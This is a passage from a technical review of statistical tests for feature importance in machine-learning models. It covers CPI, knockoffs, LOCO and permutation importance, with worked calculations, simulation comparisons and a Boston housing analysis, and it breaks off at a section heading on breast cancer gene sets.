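| 0.01 | 0.0004 | 8% | 21% | 84% |

Reducing the weight tenfold brings the score ten times closer to zero but doesn't change the error rate. Double robustness therefore helps an analyst who ranks features by score, because the null feature ends up near the bottom, but it doesn't protect one who relies on p-values in the same way. More test data make the problem worse, because the standard error shrinks while the bias stays the same. If g or r − q has the opposite sign, the bias is negative and the test rejects too rarely.

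More training data help if they improve both the model and the sampler. In a correctly specified linear model, g and r − q shrink roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of training cases. If the test set grows in proportion to n, the bias becomes negligible relative to the standard error and the t-test becomes valid, even though the variance vanishes. But if the sampler assumes the wrong kind of distribution, its error does not shrink. If the model's error in the other coefficients persists too, for example because of a fixed penalty, the test will eventually reject almost always or almost never.

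With exact knockoffs, a bad model makes the CPI less able to detect features that matter, but the CPI still controls false positives. Watson and Wright are therefore too pessimistic in warning that it will not generally do so when the model is misspecified. They are right to give the same warning about poor knockoffs.

### Conditions and rates for double robustness

Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that a score of zero can arise in two ways, each under its own conditions. The first depends on the model, and it works for linear and logistic regression when the coefficients of null features converge to zero. That convergence may take a lot of data when two features nearly duplicate each other, as in the earlier model that contained 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂.

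For the sampler route, they study a simple procedure that predicts the feature from the other features by regression, then adds the residual (prediction error) of another randomly chosen case. This approaches the true conditional distribution if the regression is accurate and each feature equals a function of the others plus noise that is independent of them. Normally distributed features satisfy the noise condition. Income might violate it by varying much more among older people than among younger ones, and the sampler would then give some young people the residuals of older people.

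They also compare the speed at which the scores of null features approach zero in a linear model with normal features and noise. If the analyst trains the model and the sampler on separate samples, the expected CFI is of order 1/n². Doubling the training data cuts the bias to about a quarter. The expected LOCO is only of order 1/n. For least squares with p features and noise variance σ², it works out as

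−σ²(n − 1) / ((n − p)(n − p − 1)).

With 20 features and σ² = 1, this is −0.00104 for 1,000 training cases and −0.00051 for 2,000. It is negative because the full model has one more coefficient to estimate and so predicts slightly worse than the model without the null feature.

The 1/n² rate describes the bias averaged over many training samples. For an analyst with one model and one sampler, the bias is typically of order 1/n^1.5, because the product 2ag(r − q) contains three errors of order 1/√n each. This bias is positive for some training samples and negative for others, so it largely cancels in the average.

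*Semi-knockoffs* extends the result beyond linear models. If the model and the loss are smooth, an estimated sampler introduces an error of at most order aₙbₙ into the loss, where aₙ is the model's sensitivity to the null feature and bₙ is the sampler's error. As in the linear example, aₙ generally affects the standard error too, so a small aₙ does not by itself make the t-test valid.

### Proposed repairs

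One repair is to require the score to exceed a multiple of its standard error plus c/√n, for some constant c, rather than the multiple alone. The extra term shrinks more slowly than the random variation in a null feature's score, so the false-positive rate tends to zero, provided any bias also shrinks faster than the extra term. The test still detects any feature with a positive population score once the sample is large enough.

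Reyero Lobo and colleagues report that Verdinelli and Wasserman, who proposed the correction for LOCO, base c on the spread of the outcome. Under squared error, whether a score is significant then depends on the outcome's unit of measurement. In the worked example the outcome has a standard deviation of 2.33, so with c = 2.33 the threshold is 0.87 + 1.16 = 2.03, and the score of 1 is not significant. Recording the outcome in units a tenth as large multiplies the score and its standard error by 100 but the correction only by 10. The score is then 100, which exceeds the threshold of 86.6 + 11.6 = 98.2, so the same data give a significant result. Standardizing the outcome first would at least make the choice of c explicit.

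Reyero Lobo and colleagues propose smaller corrections for the linear case, of the form c/n^γ with γ below 2, to gain power. They derive these from Markov's inequality, which uses the average to bound the probability of a large value, but the inequality applies only to quantities that cannot be negative, and an estimated score can be negative. The random variation in a null feature's score is of order 1/n in this setting, so a correction much smaller than that barely changes the plain t-test. Their simulations, discussed in the next section, support this.

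They also propose replacing the t-test with a test that relies only on symmetry. The sign test counts how many differences are positive. The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences by absolute size and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. With an exact sampler and independent draws, both tests are exact for a null feature, including in the example where only three cases change. For the four differences in the worked example, both give a p-value of 1/16, as does the sign-flip test.

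These tests and the t-test test slightly different hypotheses. Suppose that a feature's true value lowers the loss by 1 in 80 per cent of cases and raises it by 4 in the other 20 per cent. The average difference is zero, but with 100 test cases the sign test will almost certainly reject. The rejection is valid evidence against conditional independence, because a null feature would give symmetric differences, but it does not show that the feature improves the model's average loss. The opposite can happen with a gene that matters greatly for 2 per cent of patients and not at all for the rest. The average difference may be clearly positive, but the sign test may not reject, because it ignores the size of the differences and few of them are nonzero.

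Symmetry-based tests also do not remove the bias of a bad sampler. In the two-feature example above, the sign test wrongly rejects the null hypothesis about 13 per cent of the time with 1,000 test cases and about half the time with 10,000.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues therefore prove a bound that includes the sampler's error. It uses the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the nominal level is α, the probability of wrongly rejecting a null feature with the Wilcoxon or sign test is at most

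α + the total variation distance between the estimated and the true conditional distributions.

The bound holds for any model and any sample size, but its proof assumes that the analyst fits the sampler on separate data. The distance in the bound refers to the substitutes for all the test cases taken together. When the number of cases times the distance for one case is small, the joint distance can be almost as large as that product. With 1,000 test cases, the sampler might therefore need a distance of no more than 0.00001 per case to guarantee an error rate of at most 6 per cent at a nominal 5 per cent. In the two-feature example, the joint distance exceeds 0.9 with 100 cases, so the bound allows almost any error rate, although the sign test's actual rate is about 6 per cent. The bound shows what kind of error matters, but an analyst who does not know the true distribution cannot compute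 it.

### Testing many features

An analyst usually tests every feature in the model. If 20 features are all null and the tests are independent, testing each at the 5 per cent level gives a 64 per cent chance of at least one false positive. Burk and colleagues recommend controlling the probability of any false positive when the analysis is meant to confirm a finding, and the false discovery rate when it is exploratory. Watson and Wright control the first with Holm's method and the second with the Benjamini–Hochberg method.

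Holm's method and the Benjamini–Hochberg method both sort the p-values. For example, tests of four features might give p-values of 0.005, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, with a limit of 5 per cent. Holm's method compares the smallest with 0.05/4 = 0.0125, the next with 0.05/3 = 0.0167, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Here that is 0.02, so it selects only the first feature. The Benjamini–Hochberg method finds the largest k such that the k-th smallest p-value is at most k × 0.05/4. The fourth p-value, 0.04, is below 0.05, so it selects all four features.

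The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee requires the p-values to be independent or dependent in certain ways. CPI tests of different features share a model, a test set and often a set of knockoffs, so their p-values are not independent, and *Semi-knockoffs* notes that analysts can rarely check the required form of dependence. The Benjamini–Yekutieli method works under any dependence but divides the limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m for m tests. This again leaves one feature with the four p-values above, and the divisor is more than 8 with a few thousand tests.

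Correcting p-values for multiple testing does not automatically correct the confidence intervals. Burk and colleagues' package adjusts the intervals only if the analyst chooses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests.

None of these methods can compensate for a biased sampler. They assume that each p-value is valid on its own.

### Why CPI scores do not fit the original knockoff filter

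Barber and Candès's procedure, often called the knockoff filter, controls the false discovery rate without p-values. It gives each feature a score Wⱼ that tends to be large and positive if the original matters more than its knockoff. To keep the false discovery rate at q, it selects the features with Wⱼ of at least t, where t is the smallest positive threshold for which

(1 + number of features with Wⱼ ≤ −t) / (number of features with Wⱼ ≥ t) ≤ q.

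The number of strongly negative scores estimates the number of false entries in the list. Because of the 1 in the numerator, the filter with q = 0.1 returns either no features or at least ten. This is one reason Watson and Wright complain that the filter needs many features to work reliably.

The CPI cannot simply be used as Wⱼ, because the filter's proof requires the signs of the null scores to be independent coin tosses. To ensure this, swapping a feature with its knockoff must reverse the sign of that feature's score and leave every other score unchanged. In the original procedure, the lasso is fitted to all the features and knockoffs at once, so swapping one pair only relabels two columns and does not affect the other features' scores.

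*Semi-knockoffs* points out that the CPI satisfies the requirement for the feature's own swap but not for swaps of other features. In case 1 of the worked example, f = x₁ + x₂, x₁ = 1 with a knockoff of 0, x₂ = 1 and y = 2.5. The difference in loss for x₁ is 2.25 − 0.25 = 2. If x₂ is swapped with a knockoff of 3, the prediction becomes 4 with the original x₁ and 3 with its knockoff. The difference for x₁ is then 0.25 − 2.25 = −2, so swapping x₂ alone has reversed the sign of x₁'s score.

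Each null score is still symmetric around zero on its own, which is enough to test one feature. But the signs of different null scores may depend on one another, so the count of negative scores may be a poor guide to the number of false positives. The filter's guarantee therefore doesn't cover this case, though the filter may still work in a given application. Watson and Wright avoid the problem by applying the Benjamini–Hochberg method to p-values.

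### Semi-knockoffs

The tests described so far also need a held-out test set, which leaves fewer cases for training. This is a problem in small samples.

*Semi-knockoffs* avoids the split by never using the recorded value of the feature under study as an input to the loss comparison. For each case it creates two substitutes:

1. Predict the feature from the other features, and add the residual of a randomly chosen case.
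2. Predict the feature from the other features and the outcome, and add the residual of another randomly chosen case.

The test compares two substitutes for the feature, the first generated without using the outcome and the second generated using it. The statistic is the model's loss with the first minus its loss with the second. If the feature is null, the outcome does not help predict it, so both substitutes come from the same distribution and neither tends to give a lower loss, even if the model was trained on the same cases. If the feature is not null, using the outcome may bring the second substitute closer to the true value, and the model then tends to predict better with it.

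The analyst can apply a Wilcoxon or sign test to each feature. Because the method draws the residuals for different features independently, each null score is independently positive or negative with equal probability. The knockoff filter can therefore use the scores even if the substitutes do not satisfy the full swap condition for knockoffs.

These guarantees are exact only if the analyst knows the feature's expected value given the other features, both with and without conditioning on the outcome. In practice, the analyst has to estimate both expectations with regressions. For null features, *Semi-knockoffs* proves that the two loss distributions approach each other at a rate of 1/√n if the regressions are linear and penalized and the model is sufficiently smooth. This does not establish that the error rate is controlled, because the random variation in the statistic may also be shrinking.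 The paper conjectures that the estimated statistic will usually have the same sign as the exact one, and supports this with simulations.

The statistic also measures a different quantity from the CPI, because it never compares the original value with a substitute, and it can miss a feature that the CPI detects. Let X₁ be standard normal and independent of the other features, let Y = X₁² + ε, and let the model be f = x₁². Y carries information about the magnitude of X₁ but not its sign, so the best prediction of X₁ is 0 whether or not Y is used. The two substitutes therefore have the same distribution, and the test has no power even with perfect regressions. The CPI detects X₁ because replacing it with a fresh draw raises the expected squared error by 4.

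### What a test on one model leaves out

If the knockoffs are exact, rejecting the null hypothesis for one fitted model supports a conclusion about the population, but the size of the score and its confidence interval apply only to that model.

In the earlier example with two features correlated at 0.9, the CPI of X₁ was 0.4 for the model x₁ + x₂ and 0.2 for the almost equally accurate 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂. With a million test cases, an analyst could estimate either figure very precisely, but the interval around 0.2 would not account for the possibility that retraining would produce 0.4.

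Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, trace such differences to the choice of training cases and to random steps in training, such as the starting weights of a neural network. They compare averaging the scores of several models with averaging the models' predictions and scoring the combined model. For LOCO, combining the models gives more accurate scores because it reduces the prediction errors that enter the score. For CFI, the two strategies give nearly the same result because the same model appears on both sides of the comparison, so its squared errors largely cancel. The linear formula gives the same result for the two models above. Their average is 0.75x₁ + 1.25x₂, whose CPI for X₁ is 0.3, the average of their separate scores of 0.4 and 0.2.

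A test of importance for the learner has to account for the overlap between the subsamples used in retraining. Burk and colleagues do this with a correction by Nadeau and Bengio. If K rounds of training and testing give scores with variance s², the usual standard error is s√(1/K) and the corrected one is s√(1/K + n_test/n_train). With 15 rounds that each train on two thirds of the data, the corrected interval is about 2.9 times as wide as the uncorrected one. Burk and colleagues describe the coverage of the corrected intervals as improved but still imperfect, and regard their use for scores other than PFI as experimental.

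Cross-validation does not avoid the issue, because a case that tests one model also helps to train the others. The differences in loss are therefore not independent, so the sign-flip test is no longer exact.

### Two limits on any method

Any useful test of conditional independence needs assumptions about how the data are distributed. Watson and Wright cite a theorem by Shah and Peters (2020) that shows this for continuous variables. If a test rejects with a probability of at most 5 per cent under every distribution with conditional independence, it also rejects with a probability of at most 5 per cent under any distribution without conditional independence, so it is no better than rejecting at random. The CPI avoids this problem only if the analyst knows how the features are distributed, or can estimate their distribution well enough.

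Bates and colleagues showed that no algorithm can efficiently generate useful knockoffs for arbitrary distributions. This limit matters more for the knockoff filter than for the CPI of a single feature, because the filter requires useful knockoffs of all the features at once. The CPI requires only a fresh draw of one feature given the rest, which is usually easy if the joint density is known because the draw involves only one dimension. In most applications the density is unknown, and even an efficient sampler can produce false positives if it is based on the wrong one.

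## Simulations: how the scores perform when the truth is known

In a simulation, the researcher writes the equation that generates the outcome and so knows which features are null. By running a test on many random data sets from that equation, the researcher can estimate how often it flags a null feature (its false-positive rate) and how often it detects a feature that matters (its power). These rates apply only to the chosen equation and distribution of features. Most of the studies below use normally distributed features, which favour Gaussian knockoffs because the sampler correctly assumes a normal distribution and only has to estimate the means and covariances.

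### Error rates and power of the CPI

The largest study is by Watson and Wright (2021), who introduced the CPI and generated 10,000 data sets of 1,000 cases for each setting. Their basic design has ten standard normal features in a row, with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours that halves with each further place. The outcome is a weighted sum of the features plus noise with variance 1, and the weights run from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. In a nonlinear variant, each feature enters the sum as +1 if its value lies in the middle half of its distribution and as −1 otherwise.

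Watson and Wright used two thirds of the cases to train four learners: linear regression, a random forest of 500 trees, a neural network with 20 hidden units, and a support vector machine, which predicts from a case's similarity to training cases. The t-test on the remaining cases kept the false positive rate at the nominal 5 per cent with all four. With 10,000 data sets, random error in that rate is about 0.4 percentage points either way. Power rose to 100 per cent as the weights grew, except for linear regression on the nonlinear data. For yes-or-no outcomes, cross-entropy generally gave more power than counting wrong answers, and the sign-flip test detected slightly more than the t-test.

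The size of the test set determines which effects are detectable. With a correct linear model, 333 test cases and fresh draws as knockoffs, the t-test should detect a weight of 0.1 about 26 per cent of the time, a weight of 0.2 about 63 per cent of the time, a weight of 0.3 about 90 per cent of the time, and a weight of 0.5 almost always.

Linear regression fails on the nonlinear data because each feature contributes the same amount at x and at −x. The best straight-line fit is therefore flat, and every feature has a population CPI of zero. The false-positive rate still stayed at its nominal level, as the theory predicts for exact knockoffs with any model.

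However, the ten-feature design is an easy test of error control. Its only null feature is at the end of the row, next to the feature with a weight of 0.1, and has a correlation of only 0.07 with the outcome. Even a test that ignored the other features would often fail to flag it. Larger versions are harder because the weights repeat. The eleventh feature is null but sits next to one with a weight of 0.9, and in the 20-feature version its correlation with the outcome is 0.26. Watson and Wright report similar results with 20, 50 and 100 features when they compare the CPI with other tests, and these results are stronger evidence of error control than those from the ten-feature design.

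In the abstract of their last preprint, Watson and Wright also say that the confidence intervals achieve nominal coverage. In the journal abstract, they claim only error control "with competitive power". Reyero Lobo and colleagues found in their own simulations that the smaller of the proposed corrections to the t-test barely changed its results.

### Comparison with other tests

Watson and Wright tested three competing methods on the same kinds of data, with 100, 500 or 1,000 cases in the training set and the same number in the test set. The first was LOCO. The second, the generalised covariance measure, predicts both the feature and the outcome from the other features and checks whether the two prediction errors correlate. The third, a nonparametric version of ANOVA (analysis of variance), divides the variance that a model explains into contributions from each feature.

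The ANOVA method did worst, with false-positive rates of up to 100 per cent for random forests. LOCO usually flagged null features less often than the nominal 5 per cent, which fits the earlier result that a null feature's expected LOCO score is slightly negative in a linear model. But it flagged too many null features when the learner was a neural network and the data were nonlinear. In that case LOCO compares two separately trained networks, whose errors need not cancel.

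The CPI also had more power than LOCO on the linear data, and a short calculation shows why. Let b be a feature's weight, v the part of its variance that the other features do not explain, and n the number of test cases, with noise of variance 1. For small b and accurate models, the expected t-statistic is about

LOCO: ½ b√(nv)

CPI with one fresh draw: 0.71 b√(nv).

The fresh draw doubles the average difference in loss but multiplies its standard deviation by only √2. LOCO therefore needs about twice as many test cases to reach the same power, and it also requires retraining the model.

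The generalised covariance measure detected the most on linear data and had almost no power on nonlinear data. Watson and Wright correctly present this as a weakness of the measure, but their nonlinear design makes it impossible for the measure to detect an effect. Reversing the sign of every feature leaves the outcome's distribution unchanged and reverses the feature's prediction error. The feature's prediction error is therefore uncorrelated with the outcome's, even if both regressions are perfect. The measure would have had some power if the nonlinear relationship had mostly risen or mostly fallen. The CPI's clear advantage on the nonlinear data is therefore evidence about symmetric relationships, and only weak evidence about others.

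Watson and Wright also compared the CPI with the original knockoff filter, using a lasso on 300 cases and 1,000 features, 60 of which had an effect. The target false discovery rate was 10 per cent. When the features were independent, the CPI found more of the 60 at every effect size, but the filter found more when neighbouring features correlated at more than 0.5.

A feature's neighbours leave 0.6 of its variance unexplained at a correlation of 0.5, but only 0.22 at a correlation of 0.8. This drop weakens both methods, so it does not explain why the CPI loses more power than the filter, and Watson and Wright do not explain the difference. Both methods generally kept to the 10 per cent limit, although the filter exceeded it slightly when effects were small. This may be because the knockoffs were inexact, since the sampler had to estimate the covariances of 1,000 features from 300 cases. The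 comparison is a reason to prefer the filter when a study has many strongly correlated features and needs a list of the important ones but not a p-value for each feature.

### When permutation importance misleads

The simulation by Ewald and colleagues, in which a linear model learned the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂, has three more features. X₃ and X₅ are independent standard normal variables, X₄ is X₃ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the outcome is X₄ + X₅ + X₄X₅ plus noise. In the linear model, PFI flagged the irrelevant X₁ and X₂, but CFI and LOCO did not. In a random forest trained on the same data, PFI did not flag them either.

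Ewald and colleagues drew one data set, so their result shows that the problem can occur but not how often. If they fitted the linear model by ordinary least squares, the problem should be common. X₁ and X₂ differ so little that their coefficients each have a standard error of about 1.2, so 0.36 is a mild case. Coefficients of 1.2 and −1.2 would give X₁ a PFI of about 2.9, not far below the 4.0 of X₄, which does affect the outcome.

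They also state that only X₅ is associated with the outcome given all the other features, and that CFI and LOCO correctly identify it. But their equations imply that X₄ is associated too, because it differs from X₃ by noise that X₃ does not reveal. With the correct model, the CFI is 0.04 for X₄ and 4.02 for X₅, so on a chart that scales every score to the largest, X₄ is at 1 per cent and looks like zero. But replacing X₄ with a conditional draw raises the model's squared error roughly fivefold, from 0.01 to 0.05, which a significance test on 3,000 cases would easily detect. Judging by eye whether a score is zero can therefore mislead even when the truth is known.

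In a simulation with a different design, the random forest gave the misleading scores. Borgonovo and colleagues took their example with ten uniform features from *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*. Five features have a coefficient of 1, one has a coefficient of 0, and the others have coefficients of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. They set the correlation between the first two features to 0 or 0.9 and averaged the scores over 50 data sets of 2,000 cases, each with a new test set of the same size. When the correlation was 0.9 instead of 0, the PFI of the first two features stayed about the same for linear regression and a neural network but was higher for the random forest.

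For the first two learners, PFI accurately measured the coefficients, since PFI does not depend on the correlation when the fitted linear function is correct. The conditional scores rank the first two features below the one with a coefficient of 0.5. Borgonovo and colleagues treat the conditional values as the ground truth, so they count PFI as wrong even where it matches its own population value. The forest's rise is different because PFI departs from that population value as well.

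Their Gaussian knockoffs gave scores close to the conditional ground truth for linear regression and the neural network, with more variation for the forest. The close match suggests that they chose a separate s for each feature, because equicorrelated knockoffs would have an s of about 0.2 for all ten features, which would reduce the most important feature's score from 0.375 to about 0.075.

The ground-truth scores are estimates. Eight features are independent of everything else, so their correct scores are the same at both correlations, but the listed values for the seven that have an effect are about 5 per cent higher at a correlation of 0.9 than at 0. An error of that size does not matter for ranking these features, but it limits how precisely the experiment can check a sampler. The forest's scores are even harder to judge, because the forest explained 85 per cent of the variance, compared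 with 99 per cent for the other two learners. It is therefore a different function with different correct scores.

*TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) proposes a test to detect when shuffling makes a random forest extrapolate. In each tree, the test measures how far a shuffled case lies from the training cases in the same leaf (the group at the end of a branch). It then compares this distance with the distance after shuffling an added noise feature. Foote and Krizanc simulated 500 cases with eight features, all with a coefficient of 1, and repeated each design ten times. In one design, six features formed two blocks of three, with correlations of 0.75 inside each block, and the other two were independent. PFI ranked the two independent features lowest, whereas conditional shuffling ranked them highest.

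The exact scores support the conditional ranking. For the function that generated the outcome, CFI is 2 for the independent features and 0.71 for those in the blocks, while PFI is 2 for all eight. The forest's PFI therefore reversed the conditional order and differed from the exact PFI, which is equal for all features. With a correlation of 0.25 in one block, that block's exact CFI is 1.8, which is consistent with the little inflation Foote and Krizanc found there.

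Another of their designs shows the danger of using one estimate to check another. They set X₁ = sin θ and X₂ = cos θ for a random angle θ, which makes the two uncorrelated but strongly dependent. PFI was much higher than the score from conditional shuffling, and Foote and Krizanc attribute the gap to extrapolation. But the two scores are equal for the true function. Given X₂, the value of X₁ is known except for its sign, and a fresh draw reverses the sign half the time, so the CFI is ½ × E[(2X₁)²] = 1. The PFI is twice the variance of X₁, which is also 1. The gap they observed must therefore come from the forest, from inexact conditional shuffling, or from both. Their test flagged the dependent features in these small designs, but it lost this ability as the number of features grew towards 250, because distances between cases become similar in many dimensions.

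A larger ranking study also favours conditional scores. In *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data*, Blesch, Watson and Wright (2022) simulated six relevant features, each correlated with one irrelevant partner at 0.5 or 0.8. Four of the twelve features were categorical and the rest continuous. For each method they calculated the probability that a random relevant feature scores higher than a random irrelevant one. With more data, this probability approached 1 for the CPI, LOCO and shuffling within subgroups of similar cases, but levelled off below 1 for PFI and SAGE. SAGE uses Shapley values to divide a model's total reduction in loss among the features, and in practice it usually fills in missing features without regard to the others. Both PFI and SAGE tended to rank the irrelevant partner of a strong linear feature above weaker relevant features. The pattern was similar across 24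 combinations of correlation, outcome type, number of categories and learner.

PFI does not always fail in this way. In the nonlinear study by Reyero Lobo and colleagues, with 50 features, permutation importance also gave the null features no importance. Both outcomes are consistent with the linear formula for a null feature's PFI, which depends on whether the model gives that feature any weight. Across the studies, correlation creates the risk of this failure, but whether it occurs depends on the learner, and every learner failed in at least one design.

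### Categorical features and the choice of sampler

Gaussian knockoffs assume continuous features. A common workaround for a categorical feature is to make a dummy column for each category, with 1 for cases in that category and 0 for the rest, and treat these columns as continuous. Blesch and colleagues tested this in 2022 with four features. X₁ affects X₄, X₂ affects X₃, and the outcome depends only on X₃ and X₄, so X₁ and X₂ are null. In the hardest version, X₁ and X₃ had ten categories each.

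They compared three samplers over 500 data sets per setting: Gaussian knockoffs, deep knockoffs and sequential knockoffs. Deep knockoffs come from a neural network trained to satisfy the swap condition. Sequential knockoffs follow Candès and colleagues' method of drawing one copy at a time. A penalised regression estimates the distribution for each copy, which is normal for a continuous feature and a set of category probabilities for a categorical one.

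All three samplers worked well when every feature was normally distributed, and also when X₁ or X₃ was binary. With ten categories and a random forest, sequential knockoffs reached about 90 per cent power to detect X₃ with 2,000 cases, whereas even with 7,000 cases deep knockoffs reached only about 70 per cent and Gaussian knockoffs about 50 per cent. False positives for X₁ stayed close to 5 per cent throughout, although 500 data sets are too few to distinguish a true rate of 5 per cent from 6 per cent.

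The limit on s probably explains part of the loss for Gaussian knockoffs. Ten equally common categories need nine dummy columns, and each pair of these correlates at −1/9. The smallest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix is 1/9, so s can be at most 2/9 if it is the same for every column, and each column then correlates with its knockoff at 0.78 or more. Replacing the columns with such similar knockoffs changes the feature very little, so its score is small. If the analyst keeps all ten columns, they add up to 1, so the smallest eigenvalue is zero and equicorrelated knockoffs are exact duplicates. A binary feature avoids the problem because it needs only one column.

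Blesch and colleagues mention that the order of the features may matter for sequential knockoffs in small samples, but it also affects the size of the CPI in the population. Suppose two standard normal features have correlation r and equal coefficients of 1, so their roles are identical. The copy drawn first is a fresh conditional draw, with s = 1 − r². The second copy must also fit the first copy, which makes it more similar to its original, with s = (1 − r²)/(1 + r²). At r = 0.8, the feature drawn first has a CPI of 0.72 and the other 0.44. A test for zero importance remains valid, but a ranking of relevant features may partly reflect the order of the columns.

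Blesch, Koenen and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests*, replace knockoffs with draws from an adversarial random forest.

1. Shuffle every column separately to create synthetic data in which the features are unrelated.
2. Train a random forest to distinguish real cases from synthetic ones. Its splits pick up the dependence between features.
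3. Generate better synthetic data from within the leaves of that forest and train a new forest. Repeat until the forest's accuracy falls to 50 per cent or less.
4. Treat the features as independent within each leaf. To draw one feature given others, weight the leaves by how well they fit the known values, pick a leaf, and draw the feature from its distribution there.

The new sampler produces conditional draws, not knockoffs, so the score estimates CFI, using the CPI's significance test. In a rerun of Watson and Wright's ten-feature design, again with 10,000 data sets, the false-positive rate was 5 per cent, and all the learners reached full power except linear regression on nonlinear data. On the data with ten-level categories, the sampler performed much like sequential knockoffs.

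These results depend on the minimum number of cases per leaf, which was set to 20. Smaller leaves made the test too cautious and reduced its power. Larger leaves raised both the power and the false-positive rate, because drawing values from a large leaf is similar to shuffling them. Blesch and colleagues present adjusting the leaf size as a way to move smoothly between conditional and permutation importance. It is a risk for an analyst who needs a valid test, because the error rate at each leaf size can be measured only in a simulation. The safe size presumably varies with the number of cases and the strength of the dependence, a question they leave for future study.

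They also averaged the loss over 20 draws per case instead of one, for both knockoffs and the new sampler. Averaging increased power and made the false-positive rate more stable, especially in small samples. In the linear calculation above, 20 draws reduce the relative variance of the differences from 2 to 1.05, almost as much as doubling the test set would. This improvement takes little extra effort if a method already has a sampler.

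| Sampler | Categorical features | Power for a ten-category feature | New conditioning set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian knockoffs | Only as dummy columns | About 50% with 7,000 cases | Fit again |
| Deep knockoffs | Only as dummy columns | About 70% with 7,000 cases | Fit again |
| Sequential knockoffs | Yes | About 90% with 2,000 cases | Fit again |
| Adversarial random forest | Yes | Similar to sequential knockoffs | No new fit |

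### A relevant feature with a knockoff score of zero

One result in the 2025 study counts against the CPI even though all the features are normally distributed. In König and colleagues' simulation, X₁ affects X₄ directly and X₃ through X₂. Blesch and colleagues extended this simulation with a fifth feature, X₅, which is X₃ plus noise. The outcome is the sum of X₃, X₄ and noise, so only X₃ and X₄ are relevant. Over 50 data sets of 3,000 cases, the CPI gave X₃ a score of zero.

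The semidefinite program, which minimises the total correlation between features and their own knockoffs, produces this result exactly. Given X₁ and X₃, the other three features are independent of one another. If the knockoffs of X₁ and X₃ are duplicates, the other three knockoffs can therefore mirror their originals around their conditional means, which makes them as different from the originals as the swap condition allows. With the noise levels in this simulation (standard deviations of 1 for X₁, X₂ and X₃, 0.3 for X₄ and 0.7 for X₅), no other choice gives a lower total. Because the knockoff of X₃ is a duplicate, replacing X₃ with it cannot change the model's loss.

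The exact scores for the correct model, f = x₃ + x₄, are as follows.

| Feature | PFI | CFI | CPI with the semidefinite program |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₃ | 6 | 0.66 | 0 |
| X₄ | 2.18 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

By CFI, X₃ is more than three times as important as X₄, but by the CPI only X₄ matters. This problem arises even though the knockoffs are valid and the model is perfect, and more data would not fix it. Watson and Wright's design could not reveal it, because all neighbouring features there have the same moderate correlation and no knockoff has to duplicate its feature. An analyst can detect the problem on real data by checking the correlation between each feature and its knockoff before interpreting a low score.

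The adversarial random forest gave X₃ a positive score, and Blesch and colleagues describe its results as close to the truth in relative terms. In absolute terms it was less accurate for X₄. The correct score of X₄ given X₁ is 0.18, but the reported value is about 0.4. For X₃ given X₂, the reported 2.2 is much closer to the correct 2. Leaf size is the likely reason. X₄ differs from X₁ only by noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, and if a leaf covers a wider range than that, the draws vary too much. This error moves the score toward the one permutation importance would give, so it would tend to exaggerate the importance of a feature that is strongly correlated with another.

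### Running time

With 50 features, LOCO needs 51 model fits, while PFI and the CPI need only one. The CPI also needs knockoffs, and generating them can take longer than everything else. Watson and Wright needed about 49 hours to generate second-order knockoffs for 13,064 genes, even with an approximation that split the genes into blocks of at most 4,000. On the four-feature data with categories, Blesch and colleagues found the adversarial random forest slightly faster than sequential knockoffs for one draw per case and much faster for 20 draws, since the fitted forest can be reused for each draw. The forest also does not need to be refitted when the conditioning set changes, so computing relative feature importance for several sets is practical.

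Burk and colleagues report that the adversarial random forest takes more computation than the other samplers in their package, which does not contradict the comparison with sequential knockoffs. They also report that the package's scores agree with those of existing software in several simulated settings, with competitive running times. This agreement is a check on the code but not on the sampler's accuracy, because two programs that use the same inaccurate sampler would also agree. For continuous features that are close to normal, the Gaussian sampler is the obvious choice for speed, while features with many categories justify the extra computing time of sequential knockoffs or the adversarial random forest.

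## Real data: what the scores found and how far they can be checked

Outside a simulation, nobody knows which features are null. An analyst can compare the scores with background knowledge or another method's results, or add a feature that is null by construction and see how it scores. These checks are weaker than a simulation's known answer. We often know from background knowledge that a feature matters, but rarely that it adds nothing to the others. Two methods that share a model or sampler can also make the same errors.

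### Boston house prices

Watson and Wright applied the CPI to the Boston housing data, which cover 506 districts in 1970 and give the median house price and 13 features for each. They fitted a linear regression and a support vector machine, measured the squared error over five random splits into training and test data, and adjusted the t-tests with Holm's method. The number of rooms, the share of lower-status residents, the pupil-teacher ratio and several other features had significant scores in both models, in line with earlier analyses.

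Housing age, the share of owner-occupied homes built before 1940, significantly improved the support vector machine's predictions but scored about zero in the linear regression. Watson and Wright suggest that age interacts with the number of rooms, as an earlier study of the same data had found. An interaction can produce both results. For example, let X₁ and X₂ be independent standard normal features and let Y = X₁X₂. The best linear model is constant, so both features score zero in it. The model f = x₁x₂ predicts perfectly, and replacing X₁ with a fresh draw raises its expected squared error from 0 to 2.

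The two scores for housing age are therefore compatible. The zero shows only that the linear model gains nothing from the feature. The positive score is also evidence about the population if the knockoffs are accurate, and an analyst who had fitted only the linear model would have missed that evidence.

The accuracy of the knockoffs is hard to judge. If Watson and Wright used the same Gaussian knockoffs as in their simulations, the sampler could have produced districts where more than 100 per cent of the homes are old. A linear model that gives age almost no weight would barely react to such values, but a support vector machine might react more. Scores can also depend heavily on the model and sampler. The share of land zoned for large plots (ZN) had a knockoff score of 54 in Borgonovo and colleagues' regression with interactions, but it came near the bottom of Watson and Wright's ranking,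 in which no feature scored close to 54.

The p-values have a separate weakness. According to mlr-org's manual, *Package 'xplainfi'*, CPI tests are guaranteed to be valid only for a single split into training and test data, because repeated random splits use some test cases more than once. Suppose each of the five splits held out a third of the districts. The test sets would then have about 840 entries, but many districts would appear two or three times. If a district's loss difference were the same each time and the t-test counted every entry separately, the standard error would be too small by a factor of about 1.5, which could matter for features with borderline significance.

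### Gene sets in breast cancer

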